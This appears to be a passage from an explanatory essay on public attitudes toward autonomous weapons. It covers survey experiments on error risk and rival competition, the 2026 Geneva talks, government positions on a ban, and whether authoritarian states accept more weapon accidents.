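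Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objected to this method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Carpenter, 2016). She argued that researchers measuring the public conscience should not give people reasons to change their answers. Horowitz replied that politicians will give people such reasons anyway, and that he was measuring how people respond to them. He conceded that he had not tested a case in which autonomous weapons performed worse than other weapons. The experiments can therefore show that persuasion can reduce opposition, but not how much opposition would remain after a fair debate.

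The prospect of protecting soldiers may raise support more among Americans than among other publics. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, found that telling Italians, Poles and Germans about this benefit did not significantly raise their support for drone strikes. The study covered drone strikes in general, so it is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

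Information about errors has a large effect on public tolerance of autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and to choose between a drone with a human pilot and an autonomous one. The researchers varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The percentages below the first row are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

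| Information about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher with a human pilot | About 61% |
| Much higher with a human pilot | About 66% |

A modest safety advantage was enough to win majority support, and a larger one added little. Survey respondents in China and South Korea wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and participants in the drone experiment could not choose to call off the strike. But people may also demand less safety from a machine that endangers villagers in Nigeria than from one that endangers their own families.

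Part of the aversion comes from a belief that autonomous weapons make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans, who were given no figures, guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% chance of misidentifying its target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Yet people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so better information would probably not remove all the opposition. Naming officers who would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

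Responses to risk seem similar across countries. Rosendorf, Smetana and two colleagues ran a related experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries, although overall support for the weapons was higher in China.

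### Tolerance as a result of competition

In a Gallup poll of 3,128 Americans in spring 2025, support for developing autonomous weapons that use AI was higher if other countries developed them first. Asked whether the United States should develop such weapons, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had done so first, 53% were in favour and 32% against (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) adds that the share strongly in favour rose by 13 points to 25%.

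This reverses the order of events in the argument about risk-tolerant countries, because here a rival moves first and the public then becomes more tolerant. Tolerance and competition can also increase each other. If one country builds an autonomous weapon, people in a second country may accept one of their own, which gives people in the first country a reason to accept another. A researcher who surveyed both publics afterward would find high tolerance and might wrongly conclude that it started the race.

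As in the race models, people can accept more risk without becoming less averse to accidents, because autonomous weapons are more valuable to a country when its rival has them. Governments that want these weapons therefore have a motive to exaggerate what their rivals have.

The nine-country survey partly fits this explanation. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more favourable to military AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more favourable, perhaps because they feared facing a powerful technology they lacked. But trust in China was not clearly associated with support in any country, and people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. Because they surveyed people only once, they could not establish whether fear of a rival came before support for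 military AI.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. The American answers suggest a more hopeful situation, in which a country would rather do without the weapons if its rivals do too. In another survey, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74% wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning the weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. People can want a ban and still want to match a rival if there is no ban. The main obstacle would then be verification, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check whether a drone's software allows it to attack unaided.

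### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting rules. More than 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, but the agreed mandate is to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites a report in the Guardian.

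Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations, and the talks will now continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American opposition as well. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported that month. In 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

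The need for consensus lets one government block what all the others want, however strongly their publics feel. The United States and Russia were outvoted in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority can decide. The committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5 despite their opposition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Such resolutions are not binding.

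Governments whose publics are more opposed to autonomous weapons do not reliably take stricter positions on them. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) cites data from researchers at the campaign for a ban, which show 127 countries in favour, 53 undecided and 12 against. The twelve are the United States, Britain, Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia and South Korea. Ipsos surveyed people in nine of these countries in 2020–21, and opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters in eight. Only India's government clearly agreed with its respondents. South Korea's government rejects a ban even though its public was among the most opposed in the world in 2018.

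Military threat seems to explain these positions better. South Korea, Estonia, Poland and Israel all have hostile or potentially hostile neighbours. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which led the push for a treaty, have less reason to expect an invasion. The United States and Britain have no such neighbours, but their large armed forces may want to use the weapons abroad.

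Public opinion may still have some influence over time. In October 2019 YouGov polled people in ten European countries, including Belgium and Ireland, on whether their country should work towards a ban. Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign, noted that none of the ten governments was then working for new international law. By 2026 Belgium and Ireland were among the seven leaders. Their governments may have responded to voters, to campaigners or to the use of drones in Ukraine, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

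### Why the public has less influence

Defence ministries usually approve the use of autonomous weapons themselves. A 2023 Pentagon directive, for example, requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. Residents have no licence hearing at which to object, and the test results are often secret. Outsiders may not know whether a human approved a particular strike, because some drones can operate with or without a person choosing their targets.

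Accidents are also less visible. In the best-known ones, the American Patriot air-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shooting down a British and an American aircraft and killing three airmen. The airmen's own governments had to explain those deaths. But when a weapon kills a foreign civilian by mistake, the government that used it may never investigate, and the victim's family cannot vote it out of office. Voters at home may even consider the weapon safer because it keeps their own soldiers out of danger.

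A dispute in early 2026 made part of this hidden decision-making public. The Pentagon barred the use of Anthropic's AI model because the company refused to allow it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) commissioned a poll of 2,200 adults in March and reported that three quarters supported limits on such uses.

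### Whether authoritarian states accept more accidents

Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, argued in 2015 that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and would therefore be drawn to fully automated weapons. He wondered how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. A related argument is that such governments can accept more accidents because they can censor the news and do not depend on the votes of dead soldiers' families.

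The history of nuclear submarines offers some support. The Soviet navy rushed the submarine K-19 into service, and in 1961 its reactor lost its coolant. Eight men died of radiation within weeks, and the government kept the accident secret for decades. The Soviet navy later lost several nuclear submarines at sea, including K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and K-278 in 1989. The American submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and within two months the US Navy introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. It has since lost one nuclear submarine, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

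But the Soviet Union was also poorer and trying to catch up, and a country that is behind has reason to take risks whatever its political system. Democracies have also accepted heavy losses when they feared defeat, as the United States did with aircraft accidents in the Second World War. The submarine record therefore fits the argument but does not show that dictatorship was the main cause.

The usual reply is that authoritarian rulers want tight control over their weapons. A ruler who fears a coup limits what his officers can do without orders, and a machine that attacks the wrong target could start a war he did not choose. Soviet leaders faced this problem in the 1980s when they wanted to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack that killed them. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that they considered a fully automatic system but chose Perimeter, which left the final launch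 decision to officers in a bunker.

The desire for control can also be a reason to adopt autonomous weapons. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join a rebellion, while a machine that works as intended does neither. An authoritarian ruler might therefore want autonomous weapons more than an elected leader does and still insist that they be reliable. This would fit Work's prediction that authoritarian states will automate, but not the further claim that they will tolerate more malfunctions.

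Governments in the UN talks do not divide neatly by regime type either. Nine of the twelve that oppose a ban hold competitive elections, and China is not among the twelve. But China declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026, as did the United States, Russia and Israel.

American officials can rarely check how many failures a Chinese or Russian commander would accept, because neither country publishes its test results. If they assume the number is high, they may shorten their own tests to keep up with a rival who is in fact being careful.
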